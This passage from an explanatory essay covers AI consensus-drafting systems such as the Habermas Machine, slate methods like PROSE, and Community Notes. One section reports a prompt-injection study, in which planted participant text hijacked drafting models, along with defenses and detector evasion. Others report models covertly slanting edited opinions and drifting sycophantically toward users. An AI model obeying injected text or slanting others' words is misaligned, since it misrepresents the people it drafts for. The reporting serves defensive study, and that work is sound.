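Suppose the nine people in the invented example also have to set the length of the sign-up notice, and the operator takes the average. Three want 100 words, two want 60 and four want 30, so the honest average is 60. If only the three exaggerate, and w/c is 1 for each of them, they ask for 130 words and the average rises to 70. If w/c is 1 for everyone, the three ask for 140, the four ask for no notice at all, and the average is 60 again. In general, the consensus moves by

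sum of K × (opinion − honest consensus) / (1 + sum of K), where K = w²/c for each person

Exaggeration distorts the result when the people who can easily exaggerate tend to favor the same side, but not when exaggerations on opposing sides cancel out.

When a platform combines several channels, such as a web form and a public meeting, each person's K is the sum of w²/c over the channels. Because the weights are squared, splitting the weight equally between two channels with the same c halves everyone's K. But relying too much on a channel where extreme participants can easily misreport can increase the error. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's numerical examples, adding such a channel with 22 percent of the weight reduced the error from 0.174 to 0.143, but using that channel alone raised it to 0.441. Requiring each person to give the same report on both channels held the error at 0.148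 for any weighting.

Nobody has tested these predictions on consensus statements, and a drafting model doesn't compute a fixed average. Still, the predictions suggest a drawback of the Habermas Machine's private procedure. Participants don't have to worry about what others will think of their opinions, which encourages candor but also lets them exaggerate with little consequence. Organizers could check for this by comparing what a person writes with how they later vote. If someone calls D intolerable and then ranks it second, the organizers can ask them to clarify.

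#### Fluent writers and strategic critics

Participants who write persuasively may have more influence than those who write clumsily, even when each gets one vote. Tessler and colleagues see a risk that the reward model will predict the preferences of articulate participants more accurately. They suggest that an AI coach could help people express their views, but warn that a coach that builds rapport with a participant could also manipulate them. A less intrusive option is to reduce every opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons before drafting begins. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses this step as a security measure. The step should also reduce the advantage of writing well, but it loses nuance, and the summarizing model may introduce errors.

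The critique round could also reward participants for pretending to be unhappy with a draft they would accept. Revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, probably because minorities had more to criticize. In the invented example, one of the four who rate D at 6 might attack it in the hope of moving the text toward A. This is an inference from how the system responds to critics, and no experiment has tested it with people trying to gain influence. The final vote between the first winner and the revision limits the damage, because a revision that gives too much to one critic should lose.

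#### False participants and text aimed at the model

A voting rule that withstands four dishonest voters can still fail if someone adds two fake ones. If two fake participants who rank A first join the original nine, A beats every other policy by 6 to 5 and the Schulze method elects it. Clone independence doesn't prevent this, because it applies to duplicate candidates, not duplicate voters. The defense has to come at recruitment, where an operator can invite a random sample of people and verify their identities, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, instead of accepting anyone who signs up.

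Participants can also submit text that works as an instruction to the drafting model, which is known as *prompt injection*. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* took opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine's data and replaced one person's opinion with such a text. With Llama 3.1 8B and no defenses, 57.9 percent of the resulting statements no longer took the majority's side. Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable.

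| Defenses in place | Statements on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| Also reduce each opinion to a stance and reasons | 41.6% |
| Also train the drafting model to count stances before writing | 20.2% |

The screening model caught more than 99 percent of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions. Most of the failures that remained after screening must therefore have another cause, probably that the drafting model was bad at following the majority. The defenses also had a drawback, since the fully defended system changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack. According to the study, attackers can examine any published detector and learn to avoid it.

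These were small models writing a single statement, with no vote afterwards. In the Habermas Machine, a hijacked draft would still have to beat other drafts in a simulated election and then win a vote among the participants. The chance to reject a hijacked draft is a good reason to hold a human vote before publishing any generated statement.

### The operator's control over the question and the drafts

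An operator can steer the result without changing any votes, by choosing and wording the questions. In the invented example, "Should the chatbot interrupt people with reminders?" would probably draw different opinions than "Should people know when they are talking to a machine?" In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues wrote 175 questions and had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more from them, then reviewed these and kept about 5,500 distinct ones. A model therefore influenced the agenda before any participant wrote an opinion. An operator can reduce this risk by having people from each side approve the wording before the process starts.

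If an operator leaves C off the ballot in a selection design, anyone can read the list and ask why C is missing. With synthesis, the operator can get a similar effect by changing the drafting instructions or the model, and participants see only the finished text. The order of the opinions can also matter. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports order bias in generated summaries, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) explains that a summary may underrepresent speakers because of when they spoke, regardless of what they said. Shuffling the opinions before each draft is an easy remedy. The Habermas Machine's data include about twenty random orderings of each set of opinions.

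Operators can rerun the system in private until they like the result. If one run in twenty produces a text that suits the operator, 50 private runs have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one. Announcing the number of runs in advance and keeping all of them prevents operators from picking the result they prefer.

Some groups talk in a live chat with an AI facilitator, which gives the operator another way to influence them. So far, facilitators told to be neutral have had little effect on what groups decide. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decisions. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which involved 894 people, participants moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale toward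 the proposals under discussion. Neither experiment shows what a facilitator could do if its operator told it to favor one side.

Participants' satisfaction is not a reliable check against manipulation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, although facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. They often said the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, even though participants' shares of the conversation had not become more equal. The paper warns that relying on such preferences could lead to facilitators that serve the organizers instead of the group.

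### Tests for slant in the Habermas Machine

A model can slant a statement without anyone intending it. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested whether slanted statements had changed participants' opinions. One test, on the main experiments, found no significant link between how many statements leaned toward the majority and how far participants' opinions shifted toward it (P = 0.37).

The other test used the virtual citizens' assembly. For each group and question, the researchers calculated the share of statements more favorable to the proposal than the group's median opinion, then checked whether this share predicted how many people moved toward the proposal. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07 (P = 0.152), so they found no clear evidence that slanted statements explained the shifts.

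But a 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. At the upper end, a group that saw only favorable statements would have moved 25 percentage points further toward the proposal than a group that saw none. The sample was too small to exclude an effect of that size. Because the test compares groups with one another, it would also miss a slant that affected all of them equally. It covers only one model and nine British questions, and because the researchers were trying to be fair, it can't show how easily an operator could slant the system on purpose.

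### How models shift opinions they are told to preserve

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that language models slant other people's words. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and abortion. They asked the models either to improve a social media post or to turn an argument into one, while preserving the original voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

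All the models shifted the opinions expressed in posts in consistent directions on at least some topics. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favorable on every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less favorable. The main analysis included only posts that stayed on the same side after editing, so a user might easily accept these changes. The opinion a model stated directly was only moderately correlated with the slant it introduced (0.41). The models spoke positively about atheism, but their edits made posts less favorable to it. Asking a drafting model for its views is therefore a poor test of how it will treat other people's views.

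The researchers then modeled how such edits spread through a social network. Each person's opinion is a mix of their initial view, which has weight λ, and what they read from others. The AI edits every post, keeping a share m of the writer's opinion and replacing the rest with its own fixed position. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run change in average opinion equals the average change from a single round of editing multiplied by

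(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

People read posts that the AI has slightly altered, adjust their views, and write new posts, which the AI also alters. With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. In simulations on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and edits modeled on Gemma's, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of one round.

The editing results come from real model outputs, but the amplification comes from a simulation, not from observed changes in people's opinions. A consensus process also differs from a social network because it usually has only one or two rounds, and people vote on what the model writes. The concern still applies if all sixteen drafts tilt slightly in the same direction, because an election among them can't remove a tilt they share. The same tilt could enter earlier if an AI coach polishes people's opinions before they submit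 them.

#### One sentence in the operator's instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on the social network X that asks xAI's model Grok to explain a post. They used the published instructions to generate 1,170 statements about 78 posts on abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported it and 4 percent opposed it.

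The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. Without the one that asked for "truthful and based insights" and told the model to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a reader might not have suspected it. The audit covered only one topic and relied on another model to classify the statements. But its method would also work for a consensus system, provided the operator publishes the system's instructions.

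### AI agents as members of the group

On platforms such as Habermolt, AI agents take part on behalf of users, so a model could gain influence if many of the agents run on it. In the shape-description experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of agents in a group affected how strongly the group agreed, measured by how similar the final descriptions were.

| Share of agents | Strength of consensus compared with humans only |
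|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

The groups with the fewest and the most agents reached similarly strong agreement, but in different ways. When there were few agents, they tended to adopt the humans' language, although there were too few to be sure. When agents made up at least a third of the group, the humans moved toward the agents more than the reverse. In groups that were one-third agents, the agents supplied 60.7 percent of the final words.

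The agents had this influence partly because they shared a model and so started from similar descriptions, and partly because they changed their descriptions less than the humans did. When the researchers told agents to stick to their own wording, consensus weakened, but the agents had more influence over its content. People probably give up a description of a shape more easily than a moral conviction. As a precaution, an operator could limit the share of participants that are agents, require the agents to use different underlying models, and report how many participants are human.

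*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) suggests that values may be harder to shift than opinions about facts. Each of 127 participants discussed one factual and one value-based question with three GPT-4o agents. When all three agents opposed the participant throughout, opinions on the factual question changed quickly and more than in the other conditions. On the value-based question, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Lee and Lee still warn of "consensus theater", in which an operator stages agreement among agents to pressure people. A consensus system could unintentionally pressure participants by telling them that eight of nine people are predicted to like a draft, so it should hide its predictions until they have voted.

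### Recounting votes and tracing drafts

Outsiders can check a selection design more fully than a synthesis design, because the same ballots and the same rule always give the same result.

| What an auditor checks | Selection | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| The count | Recount the ballots | Recount the human votes and compare predicted ballots with real ones |
| The alternatives | Compare the ballot with the list of nominations | Read every draft, including the rejected ones |
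| The source of the text | Ask who proposed each candidate | Trace each sentence to the opinions and critiques |
| Repeatability | The same ballots give the same winner | Repeated runs give a range of texts |

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* distinguishes the bias of leaving speakers out from the bias of attributing to them things they didn't say. An auditor can look for both by linking the sentences of a draft to the participants' opinions. An opinion with no linked sentence may have been left out, and the model added any sentence that has no linked opinion. This check would have flagged the education campaign in the 2022 speed-limit statement as an addition. That doesn't make it wrong, but participants should know before they vote that the idea came from the model.

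Repeated runs show how much a published text depends on chance or on the operator's choice. Suppose 17 of 20 runs produce a policy like D and three produce one like A. If the operator publishes a text like A, participants have good reason to ask why. Commercial models change and disappear, and an auditor may not be able to repeat the process later, so the operator should save every draft, the exact instructions and the model's version.

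An auditor can also test for slant with made-up opinions. In the invented example, the model would receive four opinions in favor of A and four equally well-written ones in favor of B, in random order. If the drafts lean toward A over many runs, the model or its instructions are slanted. The auditor can then look for the cause by removing one instruction at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* makes inspection easier by giving its facilitator a readable rulebook and having it cite the rules behind each decision. People can check a decision against the cited rules, though the citations don't prove that the rules caused it.

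People should make the final decision by voting. The ballot should include at least one text that the drafting model didn't write and an option to reject every text. Voters can then turn down a text they recognize as slanted. They are less likely to notice a small bias that all the drafts share, so the vote can't replace the other checks.

Auditing reduces participants' privacy. An operator can publish ballots without names, but in a group of nine, a paragraph about someone's own experience may identify its author. If participants don't agree to publish their opinions, an independent auditor can read them in confidence and report which sentences of the final text have a source in them.

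## Giving several statements when one will not do

If a ballot lets people reject every text, the operator needs a plan for when they do. It can ask for new drafts or publish a *slate*, a short set of statements chosen so that together they represent the group. In the invented companion-chatbot example, a slate would show the operator that some of the nine people want reminders only on request and others want them at every session.

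### Signs that one text is the wrong output

Better evidence may settle a disagreement about means, such as whether reminders help anyone, but not one about ends, such as how to weigh candor against comfort. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes conflicts over values as partly about which facts matter. Asking each participant what finding would change their view is an easy way to tell whether they disagree about means or ends. People who disagree about ends can still support the same policy, as all nine people here rate D (a reminder at sign-up and another when a user seems mistaken or distressed) at 5 or higher. But their disagreement is a good reason not to publish a statement of shared values in the group's name.

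Low support is easier to measure. The organizers can set a minimum before anyone drafts, such as a rating of at least 5 from everyone. D just passes. Without D, the best policy on the list would be C, a single notice at sign-up. Its lowest rating is 4, so the organizers would have to report that the group had not agreed. Real groups would often fall below a minimum like this, as most of the divided groups in Bakker and colleagues' experiments did.

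The purpose can also rule out a single text. A company may want to know what its users think before its staff write the rules. If the staff saw only D, they wouldn't learn that three of the nine people wanted a reminder at every session.

### Building a slate one statement at a time

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024) introduced *generative social choice*, a method for writing slates, in a paper of the same name. The method uses a language model for two narrow tasks, called queries, and a fixed rule for the other steps.

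- The *discriminative query* predicts how one person would rate one statement.
- The *generative query* takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. If r is the size of the whole set, the model has to please the least satisfied person. If r is 1, it only has to suit one person perfectly.

With n people and a slate of k statements, each statement should represent about n/k people. The rule works as follows:

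1. Use the generative query, with r = n/k, to get a statement for the people who remain.
2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Set aside the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings for it, because the slate now represents them.
4. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has k statements.

Because of the third step, a large group can't fill the whole slate with versions of its own view.

With the nine people and a slate of three, each statement represents three people, so the rule compares statements by their third-highest rating. The model can choose only among the four existing policies, which keeps the example short. Policy A gives a reminder only when the user asks, and policy B gives one at the start of every session.

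| Round (invented ratings) | People remaining | A | B | C | D | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nine | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | A |
| 2 | One who favors A, three who favor B, two who favor C | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 3 | One who favors A, two who favor C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | D |

A and B tie in the first round, but starting with either leads to the same slate of A, B and D. Six people rate their statement 7 and three rate theirs 6, for a mean of 6.67, compared with 5.67 for D alone. A slate of A, B and C would have the same mean as A, B and D, but it would leave one supporter of A with a statement they rate 4.

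Taking the three most popular policies, which are D, C and A by Borda count, works less well. The three people who favor B are a third of the group. They all rate B at 7 but rate none of D, C and A above 5.

#### What the rule guarantees

Fish and colleagues call their standard *balanced justified representation*. A slate meets it if there is a way to match every person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement x and rating t satisfy all of these conditions:

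- S has at least n/k members.
- Everyone in S rates x at t or higher.
- Everyone in S rates their own matched statement below t.

The slate of D, C and A fails, as we can see by letting S be the three supporters of B, x be B, and t be 7. The statement x can be any text someone could write, even one that never came up in the process.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose a group S with such an x and t existed, and consider the first round in which the rule set aside a member of S. Everyone in S was still present at the start of that round, so at least n/k people rated x at t or higher. The rule picks the statement that does best by this measure, so the statement it added must also have had n/k ratings of at least t, and it set aside only people who rated it that highly. That member therefore rated their matched statement at least t, which contradicts the third condition.

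The guarantee covers only large groups that agree. The two people who favor C are too few to claim a place on a slate of three, although they would be enough for a slate of five, where n/k is 1.8. A third of the group can't claim a place either if its members have nothing in common. The guarantee also only prevents the slate from failing every member of a large, like-minded group, so some members may still be worse off than they would be with x. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger promise, that no large enough group could find a statement all its members prefer to the one the slate gives them, can't always be kept.

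The generative query has to take in the views of everyone who remains, which becomes difficult with a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough if people's preferences have some structure. The sample size depends on the length of the slate and on a measure of how complicated the preferences are, but not on the size of the population. Its order of magnitude is

k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

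where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The complexity d is the largest number of people who could be split in every possible way by some statement that appeals to one side and not the other. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people like statements close to their own position, d is 4. In principle the method could therefore represent a whole country, though the k⁴ means that long slates need very large samples.

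The selection design can also produce a slate, with participants rather than a model writing the statements. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) compares generative social choice with Pol.is and Remesh, which work this way. Each participant sees only a small fraction of the statements, so the software has to work with a mostly empty table of votes.

### The abortion survey

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 on the question of how US society should deal with abortion. They recruited a sample of 100 US residents that matched the population in gender and 2020 vote. Each person answered questions in their own words and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

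GPT-4o handled both queries. To test it, the researchers hid one of a person's ratings and had the model predict it from everything else that person provided. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two ratings by the same person differed, the model put them in the right order 87.4 percent of the time.

Writing for a subgroup was harder. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find people who could agree and to write a statement for them, it wrote well but chose the people badly. They therefore used a clustering program to find like-minded people, had the model write several statements for different clusters, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

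The resulting slate had three statements in favor of abortion rights, one against, and one from someone uncomfortable with abortion who would keep it legal in cases of special hardship and make it less common by other means. The researchers then showed 100 new people this slate and a second slate of five statements, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers. For each slate, they matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

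| Result among 100 new people | Generative social choice | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of matched statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that a statement from the other slate would serve better | 5 | 9 |

The last row reports a check for violations of the guarantee. A violation would require a group of 20, and neither slate came close to one, at least when tested against the other slate's statements.

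Of 100 strangers, 84 felt excellently or exceptionally represented by one of five statements. That is impressive, but the single prompt reached 78, so most of the success doesn't depend on the rule. Abortion is also a favorable topic because a model's training data covers the main positions extensively. The rule should help more where opinions are less familiar or where a model tends to omit some. It also gives critics a way to check the slate. Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a neglected group.

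### A budget of words

A fixed number of statements can mislead readers. Suppose nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would give everybody something they like, but would suggest an even split. PROSE, the successor that Boehmer and colleagues published in 2025, limits the total number of words instead. Each person controls an equal share of the words, so the majority view would get nine-tenths of this slate.

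PROSE first looks for statements that people would give the top rating, trying short ones before long ones. It adds a statement when its supporters' combined share of the word budget covers its length, then sets those supporters aside. When no more statements qualify, it lowers the required rating slightly. In the invented example, a budget of 90 words gives each of the nine people ten. The two who favor C are too few to claim one of three statements, but together they have twenty words for a statement about a single notice at sign-up. The operator doesn't have to guess how many statements the group needs.

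#### Guarantees when the model makes mistakes

The guarantee for the original method assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues allow for four kinds of error:

- Predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points.
- A generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would have.
- Those supporters may rate it up to δ points lower than requested.
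- The model, which tends to write too little, may search only among statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length.

PROSE's rule then guarantees a weaker form of representation. If a group is at least 1/(γ × μ) times the size that would normally earn it a statement, its members' matched statements cannot all fall short of the group's alternative by more than 2β + δ points. With β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, a group must be about 39 percent larger than usual to get this guarantee, and at least one member's shortfall will then be two points or less.

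Two points is a lot on a six-point scale, and β has to cover the worst prediction, not the average one, so the guarantee is probably weak for real models. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no method with the same errors can guarantee a smaller shortfall in the ratings. In their simulations, the slates were much better than the guarantee requires.

#### Drug reviews and Bowling Green

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The statements together could use only two words per reviewer or four per resident. The researchers used a separate GPT-4o prompt to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how well each person's matched statement represented them.

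| Average score | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with no texts at all | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

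PROSE had the highest average every time. It beat the slates of five statements, even though they were two to three times as long, because five statements left some people with nothing close to their view. Its lead was smallest on the obesity drug, where it was not statistically significantly better than either the five statements or a model that had read no reviews. Comparison with such a model is a useful control for any slate because it shows how much the model could have guessed.

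The ratings of these slates came from a prompt, not from reviewers or residents, and agreed only weakly with the predictions PROSE had used to build the slates. This makes the test more independent, but it also suggests that at least one of the two methods predicts people's ratings poorly. The abortion survey is the better evidence because people themselves rated the statements.

### One answer that lays out the views

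Someone who asks a chatbot whether their country should have military service may want an answer that covers the range of reasonable views, rather than a compromise or five separate statements. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call this approach *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of positions that the public regards as acceptable. An Overton answer and a consensus statement that records dissent can each be a single text, but the first presents the range of views, while the second sets out a shared position and notes disagreement with it.

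| | Consensus statement with dissent | Slate | Overton answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | "We support D. Three of us would have preferred a reminder at every session." | A, B and D as separate statements, each for three people | "Some want reminders only on request, some at every session and some just once, for these reasons." |
| Which views appear | The adopted view and the recorded objections | Views shared by large enough groups | Every view the writer considers reasonable |
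| How common each view is | Clear if the text gives numbers | Roughly clear | Often unclear |
| What to do | Settled | Open | Open |

An Overton answer can include a view that none of the nine people holds, which is useful when the nine are a poor sample. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a rare view may get as much space as a common one. A slate leaves less to the writer's judgment because each group's size determines its share. The Overton answer is usually more convenient for informing a single user, but an operator studying its users should prefer the slate.

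The two forms can also work together. In *simulation-augmented generation*, a model answers a contested question by simulating members of the relevant population and combining their views into one answer. Querying thousands of simulated people for every question would be slow. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random sample can represent a much larger population, and that the model then needs to consult only a few members of the sample, perhaps ten out of a thousand.

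Their basic rule gives each person a budget of 1 and each place on the slate a price of n/k. It first counts only the highest ratings as support, then gradually includes lower ones. It adds a response to the slate as soon as the response's supporters can pay the price between them. In the invented example, the price is 3. At a rating of 7, the four supporters of A buy A and have 1 left, and the three supporters of B buy B. At 6, the people who favor A or C also count as supporters of D, and they buy it with the 3 they have left between them. The slate is again A, B and D.

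On political questions and requests for personal advice, this approach met its representation standard more often than random choice or ordinary clustering did. Kraiczy and colleagues checked this only against the simulated people, and they left writing the final answer to future work. The guarantee therefore covers only the views the model receives. The model could still drop one when it writes the answer, so an operator would need to compare the answer with the slate.

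A chatbot may also abandon a balanced first answer later in the conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that chatbots drift toward the user's beliefs, so a system can look diverse across millions of users while agreeing with each of them. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for revising their own. Newer models may do better, but a test of an Overton answer should still include a second turn in which the user objects.

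### Disagreement as a result

*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) goes further and treats agreement as a warning sign. It describes a policy simulation in which AI agents argue from different value perspectives. The simulation is meant to show which perspectives favor which options and why, so a debate fails if all the agents end up agreeing. They often did, but using a different language model for each perspective greatly reduced this artificial consensus in both scenarios tested.

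*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) finds a similar weakness in discussions among language models. The agents follow good procedure, but when they seem to disagree, they are typically developing different parts of the same position. Unanimity among AI agents is therefore weak evidence that the people they represent would agree.

Disagreement among different models also needs checking, because it could come from the models' own tendencies rather than the perspectives assigned to them. An operator can check this by swapping the models between perspectives and rerunning the debate. If the model that argued for candor now argues just as firmly for comfort, the disagreement comes from the perspectives.

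Methods built to find common ground can't report that there is none unless someone adds a way to do so. The sampling method in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* is designed to return, with high probability, a statement that no group can block under an approximate version of the proportional veto. This protects a group from a text it strongly opposes but doesn't entitle it to a text of its own. People may also not like the statement enough to adopt it, so a minimum level of support is still necessary.

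If no draft reaches the minimum, a useful report would state the minimum, which draft came closest and who objected to it, and then give the slate. For the nine people, the slate might read: "We all want the chatbot to tell the truth when a user asks whether it is human. We disagree about whether it should raise the subject itself." A vague compromise would hide that disagreement and let each side believe it had won.

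### Whether agreement is the point of deliberation

Several critics of the Habermas Machine doubt that a system for public deliberation should aim at agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design leaves no room for a discussion to end without an agreement, or with the discovery that the positions are irreconcilable. On this reading, the machine misrepresents Habermas. He holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but he doesn't hold that they must reach it. In a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable", and he expects every decision to remain open to challenge.

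Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that satisfies them best. In deliberation, people are supposed to defend their preferences in front of others and sometimes find that they can't.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes this concern as a possible conflict between optimizing for consensus and the autonomy of people reasoning together. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, adds that the 2024 experiments never measured whether participants came to respect or understand those who disagreed with them. Participants may have agreed on wording while their underlying conflict stayed the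 same. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built the machine to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success, so the results can't show that agreement was the right goal.

Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the machine's builders, described its purpose more broadly in 2026. They define common ground as what people accept for a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. It can be a statement of shared values, or a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which can set the agenda for a later discussion or vote. Someone can therefore endorse a text as a fair account of a disagreement without giving up their side of it. Tessler and colleagues add that the machine's output is a proposal people remain free to reject, and that AI should not force their opinions into a single perspective.

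Participants in the 2024 experiments often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one. These self-reports partly answer Sætra, but they don't show whether participants respect their opponents more.

The reply shows that the method could serve a group that doesn't agree. It is less convincing as a defense of the system the researchers tested, which mostly wrote "we believe" statements and learned from ratings and rankings of them. A system trained that way is unlikely to write "we disagree". A fair test would give it that option and ask each participant whether the text describes the group's views accurately and whether they support what it recommends. All nine people in the invented example could agree that a text is accurate even if it recommends nothing.

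The critics' argument is strongest when the aim is for citizens to understand and challenge one another. It is weaker for a chatbot's reminder policy, because the operator needs a rule by a certain date and the nine people can go on arguing afterwards.

### When the system still has to act

Even after the operator reports the disagreement, the chatbot must either remind the next user or stay silent. If the operator publishes a slate of statements and leaves a silent chatbot unchanged, the chatbot follows policy A. The four people who favor A would then get what they wanted without winning a vote.

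If a policy needs a rating of at least 5 from everyone, any one of the four can block D by rating it at 4. An operator that sets a minimum should therefore announce beforehand what will happen if no text reaches it. If the fallback is A, B or C, one of the groups has a reason to prevent agreement. A temporary rule with a fixed date for a new vote gives them less to gain from doing so.

Sometimes users can choose from the slate themselves. They could choose between reminders on request and reminders at every session, since the choice mainly affects the person who makes it. The operator still has to set a default. Supporters of B worry about users who lose track of what they are talking to, and those users may be the least likely to change the default. The operator also can't offer options that the law forbids.

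The group could instead hold a majority vote on the slate, which D would win. But D is on the slate only because the last three people had no shared favorite. With a slate of nine, one statement for each person, the rule would return A four times, B three times and C twice, leaving D out. The longer a slate is, the more closely it matches individual views and the less likely it is to contain a compromise, so a slate used as a ballot should also include some drafts written for the whole group.

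A lottery over the statements would give each group a share of the outcomes, if the operator can accept different answers on different occasions. Otherwise a person or committee has to choose. The operator should name that person or committee in advance and have them explain, for each statement they reject, why they decided against the people it represents.

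## How systems in use combine voting and writing

In some working systems, the public votes on the exact words that other people will read. In others, the public votes first and someone else writes the text afterwards, without another vote.

| System | What people supply | How the system combines it | Who writes or edits the text | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Notes on posts, and ratings of those notes | A score that rewards agreement between opposing raters | Volunteers and, since 2025, AI writers | The raters |
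| Collective Constitutional AI | Short statements, and votes on them | Agreement across opinion groups | Researchers, after the vote | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of responses, with reasons | Researchers and models turn them into proposals | OpenAI, after the rankings | OpenAI |
| Habermolt | Interviews with a personal AI agent | The Schulze method, applied to the agents' rankings | The agents | The agents, unless users correct them |
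| Consult (UK) | Answers to a public consultation | A model sorts them into themes | Government analysts | The government |

### How Community Notes finds agreement between opponents

On the social network X, volunteers can write a short, sourced note about a post they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority would favor whichever political side had more raters, so Community Notes looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

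rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generously rater u tends to rate, f_u is that rater's viewpoint, and f_n is how strongly note n appeals to one side. The software estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, but they closely match political leanings, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for the split. The support that this term can't explain goes into i_n, the note's helpfulness score. X shows the note to everyone if the score is high enough.

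The same formula applies to the invented companion-chatbot example. Suppose the software places the four people who favor A (reminders only on request) at +1, the three who favor B (every session) at −1, and the two who favor C (once at sign-up) at 0. Without μ and i_u, the best fit to their ratings is as follows.

| Policy (invented ratings) | Mean rating | Bridging score, i_n | Slant, f_n |
|---|---|---|---|
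| A: only when asked | 3.89 | 3.55 | +3.06 |
| B: every session | 3.67 | 4.00 | −3.00 |
| C: once at sign-up | 4.67 | 4.68 | −0.10 |
| D: sign-up, then as needed | 5.67 | 5.61 | +0.48 |

A has a higher mean than B because it has one more devoted supporter. The bridging score ranks B above A because it estimates the rating of someone who leans neither way, and the two people in the middle prefer B. D scores highest on both measures.

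Displayed notes seem to reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the program. But most proposed notes never appear. De, Baxter and colleagues reported in *Supernotes* (2024) that on 91 percent of posts with proposed notes, no note gained enough support from both sides.

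### Supernotes: a new text from the losing notes

De and colleagues suspected that many of these notes failed because they were one-sided or because each contained only part of the relevant information. Their system writes a *Supernote*, a single note that combines several existing ones. It works in four steps:

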